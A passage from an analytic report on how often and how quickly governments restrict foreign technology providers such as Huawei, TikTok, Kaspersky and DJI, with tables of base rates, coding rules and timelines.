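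The share of bills that become law also depends on when they are counted. With two weeks of the 118th Congress left, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* reported 137 laws from nearly 19,000 bills. The final total was 274 laws, exactly twice as many. For the current Congress, LegiScan shows 140 completed measures out of 19,835, or 0.7%, but those bills are right-censored because the Congress does not end until January 2027.

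Even a final count is a poor measure of how serious a bill was or what happened to its contents. As Washington Monthly points out, members introduce some bills only for publicity, while other bills officially die but pass as part of a larger law. A researcher who followed only stand-alone bills would miss the Kaspersky ban in the defence budget law and the TikTok sale law, which passed as part of a foreign-aid package. An agency may also restrict a supplier while a bill against that supplier is stuck in committee. The 1.4% is therefore the chance that an average measure becomes law under its own number, and the chance that the targeted company faces a restriction may be far higher.

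### Nine concerns without a national ban

Concerns that led to no national ban are easy to find once a researcher looks for them. The TP-Link entry below is current to 20 November 2026, and the other eight are current to the end of 2025.

| Government and provider | Early concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, TP-Link | August 2024: leaders of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party ask for an investigation | A general rule on foreign-made routers in March 2026, and no exemption for TP-Link |
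| United States, Lenovo | 2006: members of Congress object to a State Department purchase of Lenovo computers | The department kept the computers off classified networks, but there was no government-wide ban on Lenovo |
| United States, Alibaba's cloud business | January 2022: Reuters reports a Commerce Department review | No public decision |
| United States, Temu | April 2023: a commission that advises Congress on China describes data risks | No federal ban |
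| United States, Shein | April 2023: the same commission report | No federal ban |
| United States, FaceApp | December 2019: the FBI calls apps developed in Russia a potential counterintelligence threat | No federal ban |
| India, Zoom | April 2020: the home ministry calls the service unsafe | Advice against official use, while private use stayed legal |
| Germany, Kaspersky | March 2022: the federal cybersecurity office advises users to replace the software | No general ban on sale or use |
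| Germany, Xiaomi | September 2021: the same office examines the company's phones | The office closed the examination in January 2022 after finding no irregularities |

This table can't be used to estimate how often bans occur. It includes only providers that escaped a national ban aimed at them, so the calculated rate would be zero. It does show cases that a list of bans leaves out, and some of the companies in it are as well known as the five famous suppliers.

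A case may still be open even if no ban has followed. Germany's examination of Xiaomi ended with a decision, but the American review of Alibaba's cloud business had no public ending and should be recorded as undecided at the end of 2025. In 2019, 13 years after the State Department dispute over Lenovo, the Pentagon's inspector general was still criticising military purchases of the company's computers. The one-year rule in the sanctions datasets would split a history like this into several failed threats. It is better to record whether a restriction came within a fixed window, such as two years from the first qualifying concern, and to keep following the case afterwards to measure how long restrictions take.

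Some of these providers may also face restrictions below the national level. According to Security Boulevard, Texas added 26 Chinese companies and AI platforms in January 2026 to the list of technologies it bars state employees from using. Under the first coding rule, that measure belongs in the separate record for regional governments.

The TP-Link case is the hardest to classify. The American rule of March 2026 bars the import and sale of any new consumer router model designed, developed, manufactured or assembled abroad. By 20 November TP-Link still had no exemption, according to Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. TP-Link could still sell models approved before the rule, but not its new Wi-Fi 8 routers. Its Taiwanese competitor Asus already had an exemption lasting until 6 March 2028, according to TechSpot's *Asus routers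 escape US router ban, but TP-Link is still waiting* (2026).

Under the fourth coding rule, a measure counts only if it names the provider, and the router rule applies to every foreign manufacturer. TP-Link is therefore a "no" for a named restriction within two years of August 2024. That coding is open to reasonable dispute, because the rule still affects shops that planned to stock TP-Link's new routers. A general rule can have the same effect as a ban on a single supplier, since officials can exempt one company and leave another waiting, and the government keeps its reviews of exemption requests secret. The best solution is to record the general rule with its date and keep the case open. If the government publicly refuses TP-Link an exemption by name, the refusal should count as a restriction from that day.

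Whether TP-Link is foreign is also debatable. Its American sales go through a California company that separated from its Chinese counterpart in 2022. A researcher has to establish who controls that company before including the case in the count, and TP-Link has to convince American officials on the same question.

### Do threats go unexecuted because they succeed?

A warning can also end without a ban because the provider gave in. Counting that warning as empty would be misleading, since the government got what it wanted. The TIES project page explains this idea for sanctions. A state that expects to give in under sanctions can avoid the harm by giving in to the threat. The sanctions most likely to work would then rarely be imposed, and the threats never carried out would include many successes.

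Morgan and Kobayashi's figures allow a rough estimate of how often threats are not carried out because they worked. Of the 625 threats they cover, 134 won full or partial concessions before any sanctions, 285 led to sanctions, and 206 led to neither. Concessions therefore account for 39% of the 340 threats that governments did not carry out. That share would be higher if negotiated settlements counted as concessions too, but on this definition most of the 340 lapsed or ended in some other way.

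Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether the two sides behave as the bargaining theory predicts. The theory predicts that threats will succeed more often when the issue matters more to the government making them, but threats over security issues succeeded less often. It also predicts that a government will hesitate to impose sanctions that would cost the target a lot, because a target that holds out anyway is probably determined to resist. Governments were more likely to impose sanctions in those cases. Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that the two sides seem to take very little notice of each other. Their measures were crude, however. For example, they inferred how much an issue mattered from its subject.

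Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the same dataset and found that threats succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the target more. The two results are compatible, because a state with more to lose may be more willing to concede even if neither side calculates as carefully as the bargaining model assumes.

A supplier with a large business at stake probably has a similar reason to offer concessions. Zoom, for example, let paying customers choose which regions their calls passed through within weeks of the first warnings in 2020. TP-Link has offered to invest $1 billion in American manufacturing (Leong, 2026, *TP-Link Plans $1 Billion US Factory To Beat Ban*) and could start assembling routers in Mississippi as soon as early 2027 (Holt, 2026, *TP-Link moves to assemble routers in the US following an import ban*). Such an offer may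 not satisfy the government, because moving production to Mississippi does not settle who controls the company.

The treatment of concessions has a large effect on the base rate. In the sanctions data, it moves the rate by about 20 percentage points:

| Treatment of the 134 threats that won concessions | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as threats not carried out | 285/625 | 46% |
| Leave them out | 285/491 | 58% |
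| Assume that sanctions would otherwise have followed every time | 419/625 | 67% |

The first treatment is correct for forecasting whether a government will impose a binding restriction, because a concession means that no restriction followed. The second gives the rate for a supplier that the forecaster already knows will not concede. The third gives an upper limit on how often governments would act if no supplier ever conceded.

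A count of technology cases should therefore record concession as a separate outcome. A case qualifies if the provider changed something after the concern was announced and the government publicly gave that change as its reason for dropping or suspending action. If the government did not link its decision to the change, the researcher should note the change and record "no restriction", which is the safer reading for Zoom in India. An enforceable agreement that sets conditions on sale or use counts as a binding restriction under the third coding rule, even if the company signed it willingly. TP-Link's offer fits none of these categories yet. It came seven months after the router rule, so it cannot explain why the government had not restricted the company earlier, and officials had not accepted it by late November.

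## How many states restricted Huawei and TikTok

Dozens of governments faced decisions about whether to restrict Huawei and TikTok within a few years of each other, and most heard much the same American warnings. The two cases are therefore the best available basis for counting how often governments act on a concern about a foreign provider.

### The 70-state Huawei dataset

Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei?*, recorded how 70 states treated Huawei's equipment for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks as of 15 October 2021. The states come from the top third of the world's economies by size, excluding the United States and China. For each state, the team searched Google News for "Huawei", "5G" and the country's name, usually selected three or four sources, and scored the state from 1 to 4.

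| Score | Meaning | States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use, with no apparent restrictions and a 5G network running or nearly ready | 18 | 26% |
| 2 | Open approach, with Huawei likely to take part in future | 23 | 33% |
| 3 | Considerable government restrictions, or operators that avoid Huawei | 23 | 33% |
| 4 | Full ban from 5G | 6 | 9% |

Six states, fewer than one in ten, had fully banned Huawei: Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden and the United Kingdom. By then American officials had spent years travelling abroad to argue against Huawei, and the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with countries that used it.

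Christie and colleagues then asked which states were most likely to reject the company. They used an ordered logit, a model that estimates how a characteristic shifts a state's chances of landing in a higher category, without assuming that the categories are equally far apart. Reliance on the United States for security was the best predictor:

| A state that is otherwise average | Chance of full use | Chance of a full ban |
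|---|---|---|
| No US alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| US alliance or partnership | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms imports from the US | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest US share of arms imports | 7.5% | 18.1% |

Troop numbers had the strongest effect, while a formal alliance was significant only at the 10% level. States with bigger economies and military budgets were also more likely to reject Huawei, and states that imported more from China were more likely to accept it. Trade with the United States and distance from Beijing made no clear difference.

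These percentages are useful for ranking countries but shouldn't be used directly as forecast probabilities. Both alliance figures are lower than the 8.6% of states that actually had a ban. This can happen because they describe a state with average troop numbers and arms purchases, while the model's highest predicted chances of a ban are for a few states with far more of either. The published regression table also lists five cut points, the thresholds between categories, but a four-category scale has only three. Five would fit the six-category version that the team ran as a check, so it is unclear which version produced the percentages.

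### What the third category contains

Score 3 combines laws, agreements with Washington and purely commercial choices. The appendix to the dataset gives a short reason for each score, and those reasons divide the 23 states as follows:

| Main reason for the score | States |
|---|---|
| The government had limited Huawei's role | Belgium, France, India, Italy, Netherlands |
| A new law could be used against Huawei | Denmark, Finland, Germany |
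| The government had signed a 5G security agreement with the US | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Slovakia |
| Huawei lost a national tender or contract | Israel, Malaysia |
| Operators chose other suppliers | Canada, Ecuador, Greece, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, Spain, Vietnam |

Operators' choices account for ten of the 23 countries. Norway, Portugal and Vietnam had no official restrictions on Huawei, and New Zealand's government had said it would not ban the company. Only the five governments in the top row had made a decision resembling a binding restriction. Adding them to the six full bans gives 11 of 70, or 16%. A forecaster who combined scores 3 and 4 without reading the appendix would get 29 of 70, or 41%.

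Later evidence supports the lower figure. Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026), a survey by a regulatory research firm, found that Bulgaria and Greece still had no national framework for restricting high-risk suppliers, although both had scored 3 in 2021.

The fourth category has a similar problem. Poland scored 4 because it had signed a security agreement with the United States and later published strict criteria for suppliers. The Czech Republic and Slovakia also signed such agreements but scored 3.

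However, commercial choices sometimes depend on government. Operators that expect a ban may drop a supplier in advance, leaving the government with little to ban. Canada delayed its decision for so long that operators dropped Huawei for fear of having to replace its equipment later.

### Restrictions that governments avoided announcing

Governments had good reason to keep quiet about restricting Huawei. China cut its purchases of Australian goods after Australia openly excluded the company in 2018. Sweden banned Huawei and the smaller Chinese equipment maker ZTE in October 2020, and the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson's revenue in China fell by 46% the following year, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026).

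Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, describe how Japan, Britain and Germany each tried to avoid this kind of retaliation. They call the result a "non-decision decision", meaning that the government excludes or nearly excludes the company without making one clear, final choice to do so.

Japan took about a week to put pressure on its mobile operators to avoid Huawei. On 7 December 2018 a newspaper reported that the government might bar Huawei and ZTE from official purchases. Three days later officials announced that government buyers would consider security risks as well as price, without naming either company. The prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said the same day that the aim was not to exclude any particular firm. The major mobile operators soon declared that they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks. On 14 December the communications ministry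 published its conditions for allocating 5G frequencies, in which it told operators to pay attention to the new purchasing policy. Japan could apply this pressure because its government assigns frequencies directly, whereas Britain and Germany auction them.

Christie and colleagues count Japan as a full ban, but Japan's measure named no provider, so it would be coded as a general rule under the fourth coding rule. Australia's announcement in August 2018 didn't name Huawei either. The fourth rule therefore excludes two of the earliest and best-known bans from the count. For network equipment, a researcher should publish the count with and without measures that name no provider, because governments had a diplomatic reason to leave the name out.

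The British government changed its policy on Huawei within six months. In January 2020 it barred the company from the core of the 5G network, which controls traffic and holds the most sensitive functions, and capped its share of equipment in the rest of the network at 35%. In July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers said the reversal was technically necessary because new American export rules had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on. Krolikowski and Hall note that opposition at home was growing too. A researcher coding Britain's policy would have recorded a partial restriction in March 2020 but a full ban in August.

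When the government announced the ban in July 2020, it also lacked the legal power to enforce it. Parliament passed the necessary law in November 2021, and the government issued formal directions to operators in October 2022. Under the sixth coding rule, the ban dates from July 2020, with October 2022 in the column for legal effect.

Germany has restricted Huawei in steps. A security law of May 2021 made it difficult for Huawei to supply 5G equipment but did not ban the company. In 2024 the government agreed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland that they must remove critical Huawei components from their core networks by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*. In late 2024, about 60% of German 5G radio sites still had Huawei equipment. The government has since agreed on a stricter law to make removal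 easier, DW reported, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt. A yes-or-no question about whether Germany has "banned Huawei" would therefore be hard to settle, but a question about the core network could be settled at the end of December 2026.

### The United States and Canada

The American restrictions on Huawei also came in steps. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee issued only an official warning, which called Huawei and ZTE a threat to national security and advised private companies not to deal with them. A defence law of August 2018 imposed the first broad restriction on federal purchasing. It barred agencies from buying the two companies' equipment and, starting in August 2020, from signing contracts with firms that used it.

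In May 2019, an executive order gave the US Commerce Department its power over foreign-linked technology, but didn't name any company. That month the department also added Huawei to the Entity List, which controls only exports. Accounts often overstate these measures. Christie and colleagues write that the order effectively banned Huawei from bidding for American 5G work, and *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade*, by Huang, Deegan and colleagues, describes the listing as a ban on American firms doing business with Huawei.

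Congress and the telecoms regulator, the FCC, imposed the restrictions that changed American networks. In 2020 the FCC stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress set up a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to reimburse small carriers for removing it. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new equipment from either company, a level 5 restriction.

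Congress first provided $1.9 billion for the removal programme, but the carriers' approved costs came to about $5 billion, and lawmakers did not make up most of the difference until December 2024. An operator could therefore be under pressure to remove equipment years before it had the funds. This makes the date of the rule a poor guide for forecasting when the equipment will be gone.

Canada announced in May 2022 that it would ban Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks. Christie and colleagues mention this as a move from score 3 to score 4, which raises the number of full bans to seven of 70, or 10%. But the bill that would have let ministers enforce the policy died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. For at least two and a half years, the ban depended on operators' willingness to follow an announcement. Under a strict reading of the third coding rule, which requires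 a legal act, it would not have counted during that time.

### Europe since 2021

The European Union has published comparable counts for several years. In 2020 its members agreed on a "toolbox" of measures for 5G security, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 member states had adopted or were preparing laws allowing such restrictions, and ten had imposed some, according to a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. In August 2024 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that 11 states had imposed restrictions. By January 2026 the number was 13, The Next Web reported.

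Only three of the 17 member states that had not acted by June 2023 did so by January 2026, which is a slow rate. Together, the 17 spent about 41 state-years without acting during that period, so the chance that any one of them would act in a given year was about 3/41, or 7%. This figure is rough because the dates of the three additions are uncertain. For example, The Next Web dates the count of 11 to February 2024, whereas Euronews reported in August that one country had joined since February.

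Cullen International's count for March 2026 is lower. Its survey of the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Britain found that only ten countries, nine of them in the EU, restricted Huawei and ZTE in practice. The Commission's 13 probably includes looser measures, since DW describes those states as having restricted Huawei's market access "in some way". Nearly all the countries surveyed had a legal framework for restricting suppliers, so many more had the power to restrict than used it.

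The same survey lists removal deadlines in Denmark, Germany and Portugal, none of which had limited Huawei by government decision in 2021. With these three and Canada, at least 15 of the 70 states (21%) had restricted Huawei by March 2026. The true figure may be higher, because this update to the count covers only Europe and Canada.

Formal restrictions can also leave a lot of equipment in place. Strand Consult's *Research Notes* estimates that about 30% of the installed mobile equipment in the EU and four neighbouring countries came from high-risk suppliers at the start of 2026. About 60 of the EU's roughly 100 mobile networks already had none, and most of the heavily exposed networks were in countries that had not applied the toolbox.

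The Commission concluded that voluntary measures had failed, and in January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make removal compulsory. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove components from listed suppliers, and the Commission would set the timetable for fixed and satellite networks later, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. The proposal would also let the Commission designate countries as cybersecurity concerns. Suppliers controlled by those countries could then lose access to EU funding and public procurement across all critical sectors, as Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains. In May the Commission again recommended that member states keep Huawei and ZTE out of their networks, but the recommendation is not binding.

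Member states have since weakened the proposal. Germany and Spain objected to binding rules, and EU governments asked for a more flexible deadline based on the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. At the end of November 2026, EU governments dropped the power to designate countries, reportedly because they feared Chinese retaliation. The draft still allows bans on individual suppliers, and Huawei remains a target, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026).

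None of this counts as a binding restriction until the law passes. If it passes and the EU lists Huawei, all the remaining member states would become subject to a restriction at once. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of that happening, and not apply the 7% annual rate to each state as if they would always decide separately.

### TikTok on official phones

TikTok cost governments much less to restrict than Huawei, since an official can delete an app in seconds. At least 15 governments outside the United States have barred it by name from some or all official devices:

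| Scope | Governments |
|---|---|
| Government-wide, sometimes with exceptions | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Estonia, Malta, Netherlands, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
| One institution or group of officials | Denmark (defence ministry), Latvia (foreign ministry), New Zealand (Parliament), Norway (ministers and their advisers), Philippines (armed forces), Sweden (armed forces) |

Including France would bring the count to 16, but its rule covers "recreational" apps in general. The Czech Republic and Ireland issued official warnings or advice. In Poland, an advisory council recommended a device ban, but the government did not adopt it, citing a lack of evidence that the app collected excessive data. Other warnings that led to no ban are probably missing here because the cases were selected by outcome.

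The timing was very uneven. Taiwan acted in December 2022, the same month the US Congress barred TikTok from federal devices. The European Commission and the Council of the EU followed in February 2023 for their own staff. At least 12 of the 15 governments then acted between late February and May 2023, nine of them in March. National device bans have been rare since. A forecast based on even an accurate yearly average would have been far too low for March 2023 and too high for most other months.

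An official denial was a poor guide during this wave. Andrew Little, the New Zealand minister responsible for the country's electronic intelligence agency, at first ruled out a TikTok ban, but on 17 March 2023 the Parliamentary Service announced one for devices connected to Parliament. In Australia, 68 federal agencies had already restricted TikTok on work phones by early March, before the government-wide ban on 4 April. Those agency restrictions were a strong sign that a wider ban was coming, and a forecaster watching only for a national announcement would have missed them.

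Popular lists of TikTok restrictions need checking before use. In 2024, news organisations counted about 39 American states that had banned the app from state-issued devices, although it is often claimed that all 50 have done so. Some of the measures covered only part of a state's government. This error wouldn't affect a count of national governments, but it would badly distort a forecast about a particular American state. Some lists also omit the Swedish armed forces' ban of March 2023.

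The Huawei scores from 2021 would have helped to predict which governments joined the wave. Eleven of the 15 device bans were in states that Christie and colleagues had scored:

| Huawei score in October 2021 | States | Later barred TikTok from some or all official devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 or 2 | 41 | 2 (Austria and the Philippines) | 5% |

States that had restricted or avoided Huawei were about six times as likely as other states to restrict TikTok on official devices. As far as the public record shows, the Huawei scores predate all of these TikTok bans, although the Philippine armed forces issued their order well before it became public. The mixed third category is less of a drawback here, because operators' reluctance to use Huawei may reflect the same political climate that later produced a device ban.

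### Nationwide blocks of TikTok

Thirteen governments have ordered a nationwide block of TikTok by name, including some that later lifted it. Their official reasons were mostly unrelated to Chinese ownership:

| Main official reason | Governments |
|---|---|
| Security and foreign access to data | India |
| Breach of a personal data law | Uzbekistan |
| Harmful content, child protection or public morals | Afghanistan, Albania, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan, Nepal, Pakistan, Somalia |
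| Unrest or armed conflict | Azerbaijan, Jordan, Senegal |

Somalia announced its ban in August 2023 but did not enforce it. The table leaves out Iran and North Korea, where much broader censorship blocks TikTok, and Gabon, which restricted social media in general in February 2026. It also leaves out mainland China and Hong Kong, where ByteDance itself makes TikTok unavailable.

Some governments restricted TikTok for different reasons at different times. Bangladesh blocked it in November 2018 during a campaign against pornography and again in August 2024 during protests. Azerbaijan restricted it during fighting with Armenia and again in October 2026 during protests over rules on the hijab. Coding only the first reason would hide these differences, so the record should give a reason for each block as well as for each country.

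None of the 15 governments with a device ban has blocked TikTok nationwide. France, whose device rule covers many apps, came closest when it blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during riots in May 2024. Canada's order against TikTok's local business and the American sale law both went beyond a device ban, but neither was a nationwide block. A device ban is therefore not a reliable first step towards a national one. Zero cases out of 15 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, at which the chance of seeing none would be 5%. The real uncertainty is larger because most of the 15 acted within a few months of one another.

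Bangladesh, Indonesia and Pakistan all blocked TikTok over its content, and their treatment of Huawei confirms that they were not acting from fear of foreign control. In 2021 Bangladesh and Indonesia were using Huawei freely, and Pakistan was open to it. Counting their TikTok blocks as security-driven would raise the number of states with such nationwide bans in the 70-state sample from one to four. Blocks over content may still be relevant to a chatbot that produces offensive or politically sensitive answers, but forecasting them requires a separate base rate.

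### India's bans of Chinese apps

India is the only country that has blocked TikTok nationwide mainly because of its Chinese ownership. On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later, on 29 June, India's information technology ministry blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, the messaging service WeChat, the web browser UC Browser and the file-sharing app SHAREit.

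The ministry said that the apps threatened India's sovereignty, defence and public order, and that they secretly sent users' data to servers abroad. It used the law on blocking online content, whose emergency procedure lets the government act before hearing from the company. Apar Gupta, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said the government had not used well-defined security criteria. The government made the blocks permanent in January 2021.

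India's concern about data predated the 2020 border clash. After a border confrontation in 2017, the Indian military told troops to delete dozens of Chinese apps, including UC Browser and SHAREit, but civilians could still use them. The 2020 clash turned this limited security concern into a nationwide ban within two weeks. A forecaster assessing India in early June 2020 would have needed to estimate the chance of a military crisis as well as evaluate the apps themselves.

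The first order made later ones easier. India blocked 47 more apps in July 2020, many of them versions of apps it had already banned. It added 118 in September, including the game PUBG Mobile, then 43 in November and 54 in February 2022, bringing the total to 321. In February 2023 it moved against another 232 betting and lending apps, many with links to China. That action was partly a response to predatory lending and gambling, so it should not be counted as a security-driven ban without further checking.

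These orders could distort a base rate calculated by provider. Under the first coding rule, the June 2020 order counts as 59 cases if each app had a different provider. Suppose a researcher has 100 cases from other countries, 30 of which ended in a restriction. Adding these 59 cases would raise the rate from 30% to 56%, although they reflect only one government decision. It is better to record all 59 apps but count the order as one case when calculating how often governments act. The 59 apps are, however, the most relevant evidence for predicting whether India would ban a particular Chinese app during a border war with China.

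India dealt with Huawei far more quietly. Krolikowski and Hall cite a description of India pushing the company out of its networks without an open ban, and Christie and colleagues scored India 3. Most of the blocked apps had free replacements, but replacing network equipment would have been expensive for Indian operators, which gave the government a reason to move slowly. India thus restricted different kinds of Chinese products to different degrees.

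### Rates by provider and level

Each rate below is a share of all the governments in its sample. The rows with 70 states all use the sample from Christie and colleagues, which excludes the United States. The Huawei rates are roughly how often a state acted after a sustained American warning. A government whose own security agency has issued a warning has gone further than most of the 70 states, so a forecast for it should start from a higher rate.

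| Provider and measure | Level | Restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, full ban from 5G, October 2021 | 5 | 6 of 70 | 9% |
| Huawei, full ban from 5G, with Canada's 2022 announcement | 5 | 7 of 70 | 10% |
| Huawei, any limit set by government, October 2021 | Mostly 5 | 11 of 70 | 16% |
| Huawei, any limit set by government, March 2026 | Mostly 5 | At least 15 of 70 | 21% |
| Huawei and ZTE, limits in practice in the EU, March 2026 (Cullen International) | Mostly 5 | 9 of 27 | 33% |
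| Huawei and ZTE, any restriction in the EU, January 2026 (Commission count) | Mostly 5 | 13 of 27 | 48% |
| TikTok, government-wide device ban | 2 | 6 of 70 | 9% |
| TikTok, device ban for all or part of government | 2 | 11 of 70 | 16% |
| TikTok, nationwide block for any reason | 7 | 4 of 70 | 6% |
| TikTok, nationwide block mainly over foreign control | 7 | 1 of 70 | 1% |

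## How long it took from first warning to binding rule

A company with a two-year contract for a foreign product can ignore a ban that arrives in the eighth year, but not one that arrives in the fourth month. The United States took four months to order Kaspersky's software off federal computers and seven years to stop its sale to the public. A forecaster estimating a delay has to decide which dates to measure between and how to treat cases that are still open.

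### Starting and stopping the clock

The table shows, for four providers in the United States, the number of calendar months from the first official public warning about the provider to each level of restriction. Each level has its own figure because a government may act at one level years before another, or never act at the other.

| Provider | First official warning | Months to a government-wide limit on use or purchase | Months to a limit on the private market |
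|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | May 2017 | 4 | 85 |
| Huawei | October 2012 | 70 | 121 |
| DJI | August 2017 | None that names DJI | 100 |
| TikTok | December 2019 | 36 | 8 |

Governments usually restrict their own use of a product before they restrict anyone else's, but TikTok is the exception. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business in August 2020, more than two years before Congress barred the app from federal devices. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the usual order will hold.

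### Kaspersky

American officials began to voice concern about Kaspersky in early 2017, amid worry about Russian hacking during the 2016 election. At a Senate hearing on 30 March, Senator Marco Rubio asked cybersecurity experts whether they would use the company's products on their own devices. One said no, while another said that Kaspersky was not an arm of the Russian government, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). On 11 May the heads of six intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with the software on their computers. We date the first warning to 11 May because the six answered as heads of their agencies, whereas Rubio was a single legislator.

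On 11 July the General Services Administration removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors (Center for Internet Security, *Cyber Alert*, 2017). This made the software harder to buy, but agencies could still use it and buy it through other contracts. A week later Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security offering information. The department replied in August that it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from it on 13 September, when the department ordered agencies to remove the software, 125 days after the intelligence chiefs' testimony.

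Congress then put the ban into law. A Senate committee had proposed in July to bar only the Defense Department from using Kaspersky products, and a later amendment extended the ban to every federal agency. The president signed the law in mid-December 2017 and it took effect on 1 October 2018, according to the appeals court's opinion, Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. Agencies probably had little left to remove by then, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought in May 2018 that they had likely finished removing the software. Replacing it was also cheap, since federal agencies' active licences were worth less than $54,000 in total, about 0.03% of the company's annual American sales. Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the law, and lost both cases.

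The ban on private sales took far longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives a date for each step, so the case shows how much the answer depends on where the clock starts:

| Start of the clock | Public at the time? | Months to the announcement of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017: a senator raises the issue at a hearing | Yes | 87 |
| May 2017: intelligence chiefs testify | Yes | 85 |
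| September 2017: removal directive | Yes | 81 |
| August 2021: the Justice Department asks the Commerce Department for a review | No | 34 |
| October 2023: the Commerce Department sends Kaspersky its initial determination | No | 8 |

An outside forecaster could have used only the three public dates, but the two confidential ones show how long the procedure takes once it has begun. The Commerce Department sent Kaspersky a subpoena nine months after the referral and reached an initial determination 16 months after that. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations. The department rejected the offer because employees in Russia would still have had access to the software, and the Russian government could still have given the company orders.

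The procedure did not exist until 44 of the 85 months had passed since the intelligence chiefs testified. The executive order behind it dates from May 2019, and the department issued its rules in January 2021. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to predict both a new legal power and its use. Anyone forecasting a similar ban today can start from the 34 months between referral and decision, although a single case is weak evidence.

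The decision covered antivirus and cybersecurity software but exempted purely informational services such as training. The day after the announcement, the Treasury sanctioned twelve of the company's executives and senior managers, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024).

Other governments made different decisions about Kaspersky at different times. Lithuania ordered its software off computers that run critical infrastructure in December 2017. The Netherlands decided to phase it out of central government in May 2018. Canada removed it from government phones in October 2023, effective immediately, although officials had no evidence that anyone had compromised government information. Kaspersky complained that it had received no warning and no chance to respond (Thubron, *Canada bans WeChat and Kaspersky apps from government devices over security concerns*). Australia barred the software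 from government systems in February 2025. Germany went no further than its warning of March 2022. Lithuania acted three months after the American directive and Australia more than seven years after it, so the directive was a poor guide to when an ally would act.

### DJI

DJI's clock starts with a restriction, because no official warning came before it. In August 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using the company's drones, citing cybersecurity weaknesses. Federal agencies and Congress then added limits one at a time, and only half of them named the company:

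| Date | Measure | Named DJI? | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army order to stop using its drones | Yes | The Army |
| May 2018 | Suspension of off-the-shelf drone purchases | No | The armed forces |
| December 2019 | Defence law against Chinese drones | No | The armed forces |
| January 2020 | Grounding of Chinese drones, with exceptions for emergencies | No | The Interior Department |
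| December 2020 | Entity List | Yes | Exports to DJI |
| October 2022 | Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Yes | Defense Department contracts |
| December 2023 | Law against federal purchases of drones from Chinese companies | No | All federal agencies |
| December 2024 | Law setting a one-year deadline for a security review | Yes | Security agencies and the FCC |
| December 2025 | End of approvals for new foreign-made drones | Yes, by reference | Makers and importers |

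The Pentagon list had little direct effect on purchasing at first. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the list now bars the Defense Department from contracting with listed companies, and that a wider ban on buying their products through third parties begins in 2027. DJI sued in October 2024 and lost in 2025. In August 2026 an appeals court rejected most of its arguments but sent the case back because the unclassified evidence did not show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The lower court may now look at the classified evidence.

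The law of December 2024 made the timing much easier to predict. It required the FCC to add DJI and a smaller Chinese manufacturer, Autel, to its Covered List within a year unless a national security agency cleared them. A company normally avoids a ban if officials do nothing, but under this law their inaction would have triggered one. Officials issued a security determination on 21 December 2025 and the FCC published its notice the next day, as Goodwin's *FCC Covered List Expansions* (2025) records. The notice came one day before the deadline.

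The measure also went further than the law required by covering every foreign maker of drones and critical components. Reuters' *US Blocks Import, Sale of DJI, Other Foreign Drones* (2025) reports that none of them can now get the FCC approval needed to sell new models in the United States. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security can grant waivers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The listing does not name DJI directly, but it incorporates the section of the 2024 law that does. That part therefore counts as a restriction on DJI under the fourth coding rule, while the rest of the measure counts as a general rule. The distinction matters in practice because the restrictions on DJI would still apply if it moved production to the United States.

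DJI's products were much harder to replace than Kaspersky's. DJI had over half of the American commercial drone market, according to statistics in Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). The FCC let owners keep flying models it had already authorised, according to McNabb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Drones and Components to Covered List* (2025).

### Estimating the wait when some cases are undecided

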